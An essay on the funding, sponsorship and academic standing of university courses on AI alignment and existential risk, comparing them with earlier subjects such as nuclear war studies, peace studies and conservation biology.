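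Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is due to answer questions in this autumn's course on 22 October, which will test the company's influence more directly. Students rarely get to question someone with so much power over the subject they are studying, so refusing the chance would be a waste. But it is awkward for a student to press a speaker who runs the company where the professor works. Barak could let students submit questions anonymously, have someone from outside OpenAI choose among them, and assign METR's report on the Hugging Face attack beforehand.

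### Company speakers and company money elsewhere

Safety courses at other universities also invite company staff. Two of the four guest lecturers at the University of Oxford came from Google DeepMind, and the others were Yoshua Bengio of Montréal and an Oxford governance researcher. Stanford's CS120 had guests from OpenAI on AI and mental health and from Anthropic on jailbreaks, along with academics from Stanford and Chicago. Company researchers often know how the largest models work because they helped build them, so a course without these researchers would lose useful evidence. A second speaker would help with the OpenAI talk on mental health, since the company has an interest in how people judge its chatbot's effect on vulnerable users.

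Other AI courses have such guests too. Stanford's CS 153 on frontier AI has 500 places and a waiting list, and its speakers include Altman and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, according to The Stanford Daily's *500 and counting* (2026). Michael Abbott, one of its instructors, said the speakers would share how students "should be thinking about their careers". Anyone who objects to a safety course because it recruits for AI non-profits should also object to a much larger course that helps recruit for AI companies.

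Donors with a stake in the industry also give universities far more than alignment courses have ever received. Observer's *The Tech Billionaires Funding A.I.’s Next Chapter on Campus* (2026) describes nine large gifts, including $108.3 million of computing time from Jensen and Lori Huang's foundation. The foundation bought the time from CoreWeave, a cloud company that uses Nvidia's technology and has received a $2 billion investment from Nvidia. The gift gives researchers computers they could not otherwise afford and also benefits Nvidia's business.

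The University of Southern California received $33,000 for a course on debates about longtermism and, in May 2026, $200 million from Mark Stevens, a venture capitalist on Nvidia's board, and his wife, Mary. The Los Angeles Times article *A historic $200-million USC gift from Nvidia board member* (2026) reports that the larger gift will pay for recruiting academics who work on AI in fields from medicine to film, and mentions no role for the couple in choosing them. But if a university hires dozens of people to apply AI and nobody to study how it fails, its courses will reflect that for decades, even if the donor has no say in them.

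### The Koch gifts

A contract can give a donor some control over who is hired to teach. Charles Koch is an industrialist who favours free markets, and his foundation has supported economics teaching at many American universities. In 2008 it agreed to give Florida State University $1.5 million, partly for new posts in economics. The foundation would pay for a post only if an advisory board it had chosen approved the candidate, and it could withdraw its money if it was dissatisfied. The terms caused a public row in 2011, and the university revised the agreement after a faculty committee reviewed them.

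George Mason University in Virginia had a similar dispute. In 2018 it released old agreements under which donors, including Koch's foundation, had helped to choose or assess some professors. The university had kept the final decision on appointments, but its president said the agreements fell short of his standards for academic independence. Later that year the foundation said it would publish its future multi-year agreements with universities.

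Another donor, the charitable arm of the bank BB&T, paid for courses on capitalism, and some of its agreements required students to read Ayn Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged*. Assigning Rand is reasonable in a course on political economy, but the objection is that the bank chose the book, so students could not tell whether their professor thought it worth reading.

The published terms of the alignment and extinction grants contain nothing like the Florida State contract or the Rand requirement. Coefficient Giving chose topics and proposals, but professors kept control of their readings and marks. It can still decline to fund a course again, just as Koch's foundation could stop paying for a post. This matters less for a course that cost $30,000 to develop, because a department can keep teaching it from its ordinary budget.

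### Safeguards that would work here

The Koch disputes suggest that universities should publish gift agreements in full and keep donors out of appointments and syllabuses. Open Philanthropy did part of this by publishing grant amounts, purposes and the general terms of its course scheme. But a short grant description can leave out conditions on renewal that are in the signed agreement. A university that accepts the 2026 offer to spread Harvard's seminar could do better by publishing the agreement and stating that its own teacher may change any reading or drop any session.

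Students also need to know who funds a course, and few of them will search a grant database to find out. UC San Diego's *DSC 291 Safety in Generative AI (Fall 2025)* (2025) thanks the company Thinking Machines on the course page for access to Tinker, its tool for adapting AI models, and adds that sponsorship "does not influence grading, content, or academic policies". The notice is easy to provide and appears where students will read it, but it is only a promise. A colleague with no tie to the sponsor could check it by reading the syllabus before the course starts and a few marked projects afterwards, especially any that found faults in the sponsor's product.

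Disclosure will get harder if the AI companies sell shares to the public. Stan reports that Alexander Berger, chief executive of Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go ahead with their planned listings. If he is right, many future donors to AI safety would be shareholders in the companies that safety courses examine. Such a donor might be more willing to fund a course on making AI models reliable than one that considers halting their development. Students would not learn of that interest from a foundation's name alone, so courses should also disclose whether the foundation or its main donors hold a large stake in an AI company.

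## What happened when earlier subjects born of alarm or activism entered universities?

Several university subjects began with fear of a catastrophe or a campaign to prevent one. American colleges added courses on nuclear war in the early 1980s, but interest in them fell after the Cold War. Peace studies and conservation biology fared better, and have their own journals, professional societies and, in some places, permanent staff. Alignment began in a similar way, but unlike the earlier subjects, it has a large private industry that hires its students and builds the technology they study.

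### Courses on nuclear war

In January 1981, 153 students were taking a University of Oregon sociology course called "War in the Nuclear Age". Courses at that level usually drew about 25. The instructor, Joseph Austin, thought the students came because they were scared, Leopard reported in *Students fret over possible war* (1981). Americans had worried about nuclear weapons before and then largely stopped, as Boyer describes in *From Activism to Apathy*, a history of the years 1963 to 1980.

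In 1982 more than 125 administrators and scholars met to discuss what universities should do about nuclear war. The Carnegie Corporation, a foundation, paid for the meeting. According to Education Week's *Scholars Seek To Define Academy's Role in Atomic Debate* (1982), Adele Simmons, president of Hampshire College, wanted to take the subject away from "the lunatic fringe" and put it at the centre of respected universities. Richard Lyman, president of the Rockefeller Foundation, agreed that universities had a role but warned them not to put all their energy into protest.

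Robert Jay Lifton, a psychiatrist at Yale, described two obstacles to teaching about nuclear war that alignment teachers would recognise. Universities gave academics few rewards for teaching courses that crossed departments. They also saw teaching as passing on material with a long research record, whereas a class on nuclear war had to construct a "narrative of potential extinction" about something people partly had to imagine.

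Campaign groups supplied some of the teaching materials, much as AI safety organisations now do for student clubs. Ground Zero, which said it took no position on nuclear weapons, wrote a curriculum for high schools and colleges. Education Week (1982) reported that the Federation of American Scientists had started a project to promote study groups, course units and whole courses.

Campaigners also spoke in class. A political scientist and an engineering professor ran one popular ten-week course at Dartmouth. Its visiting lecturers included the director of United Campuses to Prevent Nuclear War and former government officials, according to Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *A Universal Concern*. By the end of the course, students had begun educating their peers about the issue, which could be a sign of either good teaching or recruitment.

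Research on arms control had started earlier and had richer sponsors. In 1973 the Ford Foundation gave Harvard $3 million and Cornell $400,000 for research and teaching on the subject. Ford's president and Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist, worried that nobody would replace the experts of the Second World War generation. Doty led the Harvard centre that Ford funded, and he was still teaching in the late 1980s. Cohn reported in *Class on Nuclear War Offers Trip to Omaha* that Doty's course "The Nuclear Age" was to include visits to a nuclear submarine base and a bomber headquarters.

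Most of the large foundations and many students lost interest when the Cold War ended. Abel (2005) wrote in *War Studies' Fall From Grace* that the study of war had declined dramatically since 1989 as students of international relations turned to global trade. At Notre Dame, a physics course on nuclear weapons shrank from three hours to one as interest waned and its founder retired. The Daily Free Press reported on a survey from the early 2000s in which only 10 of 78 institutions had more than one undergraduate course focused on weapons of mass destruction.

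Fear of nuclear weapons later brought some students back. The University of Notre Dame's *Student interest revives nuclear warfare course* describes how the physicist Michael Wiescher took over the shortened course, which had barely survived its founder's retirement. He raised the class size from 18 to 24 and hoped to make it a full course again.

A later survey, *Undergraduate disarmament and nonproliferation education*, counted 524 courses at 75 highly ranked American institutions between 2016 and 2018, or about seven at each. This doesn't show that the subject had recovered, because the survey included any course that clearly dealt with weapons of mass destruction, even if most of it was about something else. It did find one course, at the University of Illinois, that an instructor there traced back some 35 years to the 1983 crisis over nuclear missiles in Europe.

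### Peace studies

Peace studies began in 1948, when the president of Manchester College, a church college in Indiana, invited a history professor, Gladdys Muir, to set up the first programme. According to Manchester University, Muir thought the work suited colleges founded on faith better than secular public universities. The university's *History of MU Peace Studies* reports that 23 years passed before another American institution offered an undergraduate major in the subject.

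The Vietnam War and then the nuclear arms race brought much faster growth. The first figure below comes from *Peace in the Classroom* (Bellitto and colleagues, 1987), the last from Fox News' *Peace Studies Programs Thrive in Post Sept 11 Climate*, and the rest from *A Portrait of University Peace Studies in North America and Western Europe* (Harris, Fisk and Rank).

| Year | American programmes | Kind of count |
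|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 6 | Figure from a national consortium for peace studies |
| 1981 | 75 | Curriculum guide |
| 1986 | 100 | The consortium's directory |
| Late 1980s | 150 | One expert's estimate |
| 1995 | 136 | The consortium's directory |
| Soon after September 2001 | About 250 | News report |

The last three rows come from different kinds of source, so they are weak evidence of a fall and recovery. The safest comparison is between the 1986 and 1995 figures from the same directory, which show that the number of programmes grew by about a third. The number therefore kept rising through the end of the Cold War.

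Few students majored in peace studies, however. Berkeley's programme taught 350 students in 1987, of whom 30 were majors. Wayne State University in Detroit had three or four majors at a time, and they had to take a second, more traditional major. Harris and his co-authors found that a campus typically had no more than 20 majors even in the 1990s.

Critics said the teaching was propaganda. In *The New York Times* in 1985, Herbert London, a dean at New York University, called his university's new minor an attempt by liberal academics to impose their "brand of peace" on unwary students. Others complained that the programmes assigned only antinuclear books, such as Jonathan Schell's *The Fate of the Earth*.

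The Christian Science Monitor's *Grading the peace teachers. The critics are unfair or uninformed* defended peace studies in 1986. It argued that nobody requires every economics course to be balanced, and that a university needs balance only across its whole curriculum, where military views were already common. This argument holds if students take the other courses. Most of these students probably did, since they were minoring in peace studies or taking a single class. The same argument would apply to an alignment elective in a computer science degree, but not to a first-year course that is the only one a student takes on extinction.

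A review of academic work settled a similar dispute in Britain. In 1973, a Quaker initiative led the University of Bradford to open a peace studies department. In the 1980s, the media and some officials portrayed its research on nuclear weapons as appeasement of the Soviet Union. In 1984, Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher reportedly asked whether "that peace studies problem" had been dealt with. Peter Swinnerton-Dyer, who headed the body that funded British universities, then visited Bradford and read exam scripts and publications. His assessment was positive, as Grove recounts in *Can peace studies thrive in the era of 'strongmen' leaders?* (2026).

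Swinnerton-Dyer's inspection is better evidence than a debate over reading lists, because exam scripts show what students could argue and how examiners marked it. A university facing complaints about an extinction course could ask an outside academic to carry out a similar inspection.

By the late 1990s, Bradford's department had 19 academic staff and about 300 students, a staff and student body that most American programmes lacked. Sweden's parliament gave a peace research institute in Stockholm more than $2.5 million a year, and Uppsala University had a full professorship in the subject. The field's journals developed alongside these institutes. Norwegian researchers started the *Journal of Peace Research* in 1964, a few years after Americans founded the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*.

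In the United States, by contrast, most of the courses depended on professors who organised them on their own time. Harris and colleagues found some evidence that Canadian programmes disappeared when the academics who created them retired.

### Conservation biology

Conservation biologists wanted to save species and habitats, but their field also had a parent science, biology. In the article that defined the field, Soulé (1985) wrote that it relates to the rest of biology as surgery does to physiology. He called it a "crisis discipline", in which people must act before they know all the facts. A biologist may have to say which part of a forest to protect before anyone has studied every animal in it, just as a surgeon must treat a bleeding patient without a complete theory of the body.

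Soulé's point was mainly about decisions, though it could sound like an excuse for weak evidence. A biologist can recommend a reserve while admitting that the population estimates behind it are poor. Geoffrey Irving makes the same kind of argument for pausing AI development.

Soulé was only an adjunct professor at Michigan when the article appeared, having left a full-time post at the University of California to enter a Buddhist monastery. He built the field partly by telephone. In the Society for Conservation Biology's *The Soul(é) of Conservation*, a scientist remembers Soulé, then a stranger, calling with an invitation to a meeting about conservation. When the scientist asked what conservation was, Soulé replied, "Well, whatever it is, you are doing it!"

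More than 200 people attended the new society's first annual meeting, in Montana in 1987. According to Reflections on Papers Past's *Revisiting Soule 1985* (2021), the field now has many journals and thousands of professionals around the world. It never faced the problem that teachers of nuclear war had after 1989, when the danger appeared to recede within a few years, because species continued to disappear regardless of public opinion.

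### A theory of intellectual movements

*A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, by the sociologists Frickel and Gross (2005), tries to explain why some new fields succeed. It treats a new field as something like a political movement. Its members work together on a research programme that other scholars resist, and they compete for posts, money and attention. Women's studies fits this description. Frickel notes that universities began creating degrees in it in the 1970s, at about the same time as degrees in African American and Chicano studies.

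The theory has four conditions. A movement is more likely to start when high-status scholars are unhappy with the main ideas in their field, because their status makes it less risky to break with those ideas. It is more likely to succeed if it can get resources, such as jobs, funding, prestige and rare equipment or data. It also needs places such as laboratories, conferences and departments, where members can regularly meet possible recruits. Finally, members have to present their ideas in a way that fits what other scholars already care about. Soulé did this when he told a colleague by telephone that joining the new field would mean carrying on with the same work.

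The other cases also fit the theory. Peace researchers complained that the study of international relations had given up on preventing war. Those in Sweden and at Bradford had paid posts, and their programmes were more secure than the American ones. But these are only a few cases, and the theory does not specify how much of each condition a movement needs, so a defender could explain almost any failure afterwards by finding a condition that the movement had not fully met. Understanding Society's *Mechanisms and intellectual movements* (2014), a post on a social science blog, credits the theory with useful generalisations but objects that it explains little about how particular institutions and networks produce change.

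People in AI safety have known about the theory since at least 2014, when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on alignment, published Muehlhauser's interview with Frickel, *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*. Frickel said scientists were largely mistaken to think the best new ideas drive science. In his view, winning ideas need supporters who build alliances and organise.

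### Alignment and existential risk studies, condition by condition

Alignment now has support from high-status scholars. Stuart Russell revised his textbook because he was unhappy with the idea of machines that pursue fixed goals. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most famous researchers in machine learning, have warned about the dangers. But many of the early ideas came from forum writers with little academic standing. The first condition therefore explains alignment's entry into computer science departments better than its origins.

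Existential risk studies also had prominent founders. Nick Bostrom at Oxford and Huw Price at Cambridge were established philosophers who thought academics had neglected the largest dangers. They had less influence over scientists than Russell did, because computer scientists don't change their textbooks when a philosopher criticizes their field.

Both subjects have had generous donors, but money is only one of the resources in the theory. Alignment researchers can now publish at the main machine learning conferences, which helps them compete for academic jobs. Permanent teaching posts are harder to get, and Stanford's CS120 has depended on a postdoctoral fellow. Access to rare equipment is another weakness, because academics can't examine the inner workings of the most powerful commercial models unless the companies let them. A biologist can study a forest, at least from a distance, without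 the permission of whoever is cutting it down.

Existential risk studies has even fewer academic posts. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute closed despite its fame. Cambridge's new master's degree gives the subject a more secure base, because paying students create a regular need for teachers.

Alignment does best on having places to recruit, since it has clubs, courses and research training programmes. But the theory is about building a field within universities, and many alignment recruits take jobs elsewhere. Existential risk studies can recruit from the classes at Stanford and Chicago, though there are few academic jobs for its graduates.

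Alignment is also easier to present to other scholars. An engineer doesn't need to believe in an AI takeover to want a system that follows instructions or resists jailbreaks. This may be one reason the technical courses spend so little time on extinction. AI ethicists such as Timnit Gebru have been much harder to persuade, because they see the movement as a rival for attention.

"Existential risk" is harder to present because its usual definition includes a moral theory. The broader names that Cambridge and Stanford chose for their programmes would make sense to somebody who studies earthquakes or famine and has no opinion about the far future.

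By Frickel and Gross's conditions, alignment has good prospects in computer science, while existential risk studies will probably stay small and depend on a few universities. Frickel and Gross deliberately leave aside whether a movement's ideas are true, so a university can't use alignment's success at winning academic posts as evidence that the subject deserves them.

### Separate departments or absorption?

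The milder critics of peace studies in the 1980s thought it should be taught within existing subjects. Most colleges did something close to this. The Christian Science Monitor's *Grading the peace teachers. What it takes for a program to succeed* reported in 1986 that most campuses in the field offered a minor or concentration linked to their existing majors, and only a few of the best-known programmes had a full major. Programmes lasted longer where they suited the college's existing purpose, such as a religious mission or training for community service.

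Teaching a subject within existing departments is cheap and lets students keep a conventional degree, but it also makes the subject easy to drop. The nuclear weapons course at Notre Dame went from three hours to one without anyone having to close a department. A separate department is harder to get rid of, but it gives opponents a single target. Thatcher could ask about Bradford's peace studies "problem" because Bradford had a department with that name. A minister would have found it difficult to object to a few lectures spread across physics, history and politics.

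Bradford's department has survived for more than 50 years, though it now includes international development. Its head, Rhys Kelly, told Grove that other subjects now cover some of what it used to. Human geographers, for instance, study how conflict divides cities. This is a kind of success for the ideas, though it leaves the department with less that is uniquely its own.

Conservation biology had its own society, journal and name, but its members could still call themselves biologists. Alignment could develop in the same way within computer science. Existential risk studies has no obvious parent department because its subjects range from viruses to moral philosophy, so it faces Lifton's problem that academics get little credit for work outside their own discipline.

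The number of paid posts seems to matter more than whether a subject has its own department. The European peace programmes had paid staff, while the American ones relied mostly on volunteers. Paid posts may not explain the whole difference, though, because Europe's universities were less open to new subjects and may have accepted only the strongest proposals.

Donors have found it hard to make universities keep paying. In 1978 the Ford Foundation gave Cornell $500,000 towards an endowment for peace studies. Cornell was to add $250,000, plus a yearly payment that would start at $30,000 and rise. A professor in the programme later wrote that the university never made the yearly payments. In 2002 the MacArthur Foundation offered to fund posts for scientists working on security, provided that universities paid for them afterwards. Many universities used the money for existing posts.

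A permanent post would protect an alignment course far better than a summer grant. The university would need to commit its own money first and avoid hiring terms like those attached to the Koch gifts.

### Did academic standing weaken the cause?

In the early 1980s, peace studies courses dealt heavily with war and nuclear weapons. As the field became more established, its courses changed, and by the 1990s many covered domestic violence, street crime and the settlement of everyday disputes. In 1987, a recent Wayne State graduate who wanted a career in international conflict resolution was learning mediation on quarrels between neighbours about "barking dogs".

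Respectability probably wasn't the main reason for this change, which a campaigner against nuclear weapons could reasonably call a retreat. The Cold War had ended, American cities were violent, and schools and courts wanted trained mediators. Bradford, which had as much academic standing as any programme in the field, continued to study arms control.

Funders can also soften a cause. In 2015 the researchers Judith Reppy and Catherine Kelleher asked the MacArthur Foundation to support their project on a world without nuclear weapons. Its staff told them to study "nuclear stability at low numbers" instead. The new topic assumed that some weapons would remain, which the researchers had wanted to question.

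Conservation biologists argued publicly over their field's original purpose. *What is Conservation Science?* (Kareiva and Marvier, 2012) revised Soulé's principles and placed his field within a broader one that also studies people. Discover's *The Future of Conservation* described conservationists as having moved far from the urgency of the 1980s, though it noted that the editor of the field's main journal still considered the core mission intact. Paying attention to farmers and fishermen may make a conservation plan more likely to work, so a less urgent tone does not necessarily mean a weaker commitment to saving species.

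A similar change is visible in alignment. By 2025 Princeton's seminar was about "safety risks" and no longer about "existential" ones. People who entered the field because they feared extinction may see this as a loss. For a university it is mostly an improvement, because students who don't share that fear can take the course without first accepting its premise. It would be a real loss if no course anywhere still examined the case for extinction risk in detail.

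### Where the comparison fails

The biggest difference between alignment and these earlier subjects is the AI industry. Peace studies graduates went into mediation, teaching, law, government and volunteer work, and most jobs directly related to peace paid little. An alignment student can work for the company whose model she tested in class. Demand for alignment courses could therefore last even if people stop worrying about extinction, because companies will still want their products to follow instructions. It could also fall quickly if AI companies cut their safety staff, however serious the danger is at the time.

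Nuclear weapons experts also had a powerful employer, the government, and their ties to it damaged trust. At the 1982 meeting, George Rathjens, an MIT political scientist who had worked for the Defense Department, doubted that scientists could be effective in campus programmes. He said the public didn't trust them, largely because so many had advised the government or taken its money. Alignment teachers who receive company salaries or own company shares may face the same suspicion.

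But many physicists were independent enough to refuse. By 1987 more than half of the physicists in America's top 20 physics departments had pledged not to work on "Star Wars", President Reagan's planned defence against nuclear missiles. They could still do physics without that work. An alignment researcher who boycotts the AI companies may lose access to the most powerful models, and so lose the chance to find out whether those models are dangerous.

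Companies' needs could also narrow what students learn, since a firm has more reason to pay for a safer chatbot than for research on whether it should stop building more powerful models. Peace studies had less of this problem because no large employer wanted only part of what it taught.

Existential risk studies is closer to the older cases. No industry hires people to compare pandemics with nuclear winter, so enrolment is more likely to rise and fall with public concern, as it did at Oregon and Notre Dame. But if fear of AI fades, its teachers can spend more weeks on engineered viruses without having to close the course, which gives them an advantage over those who taught only about nuclear war.
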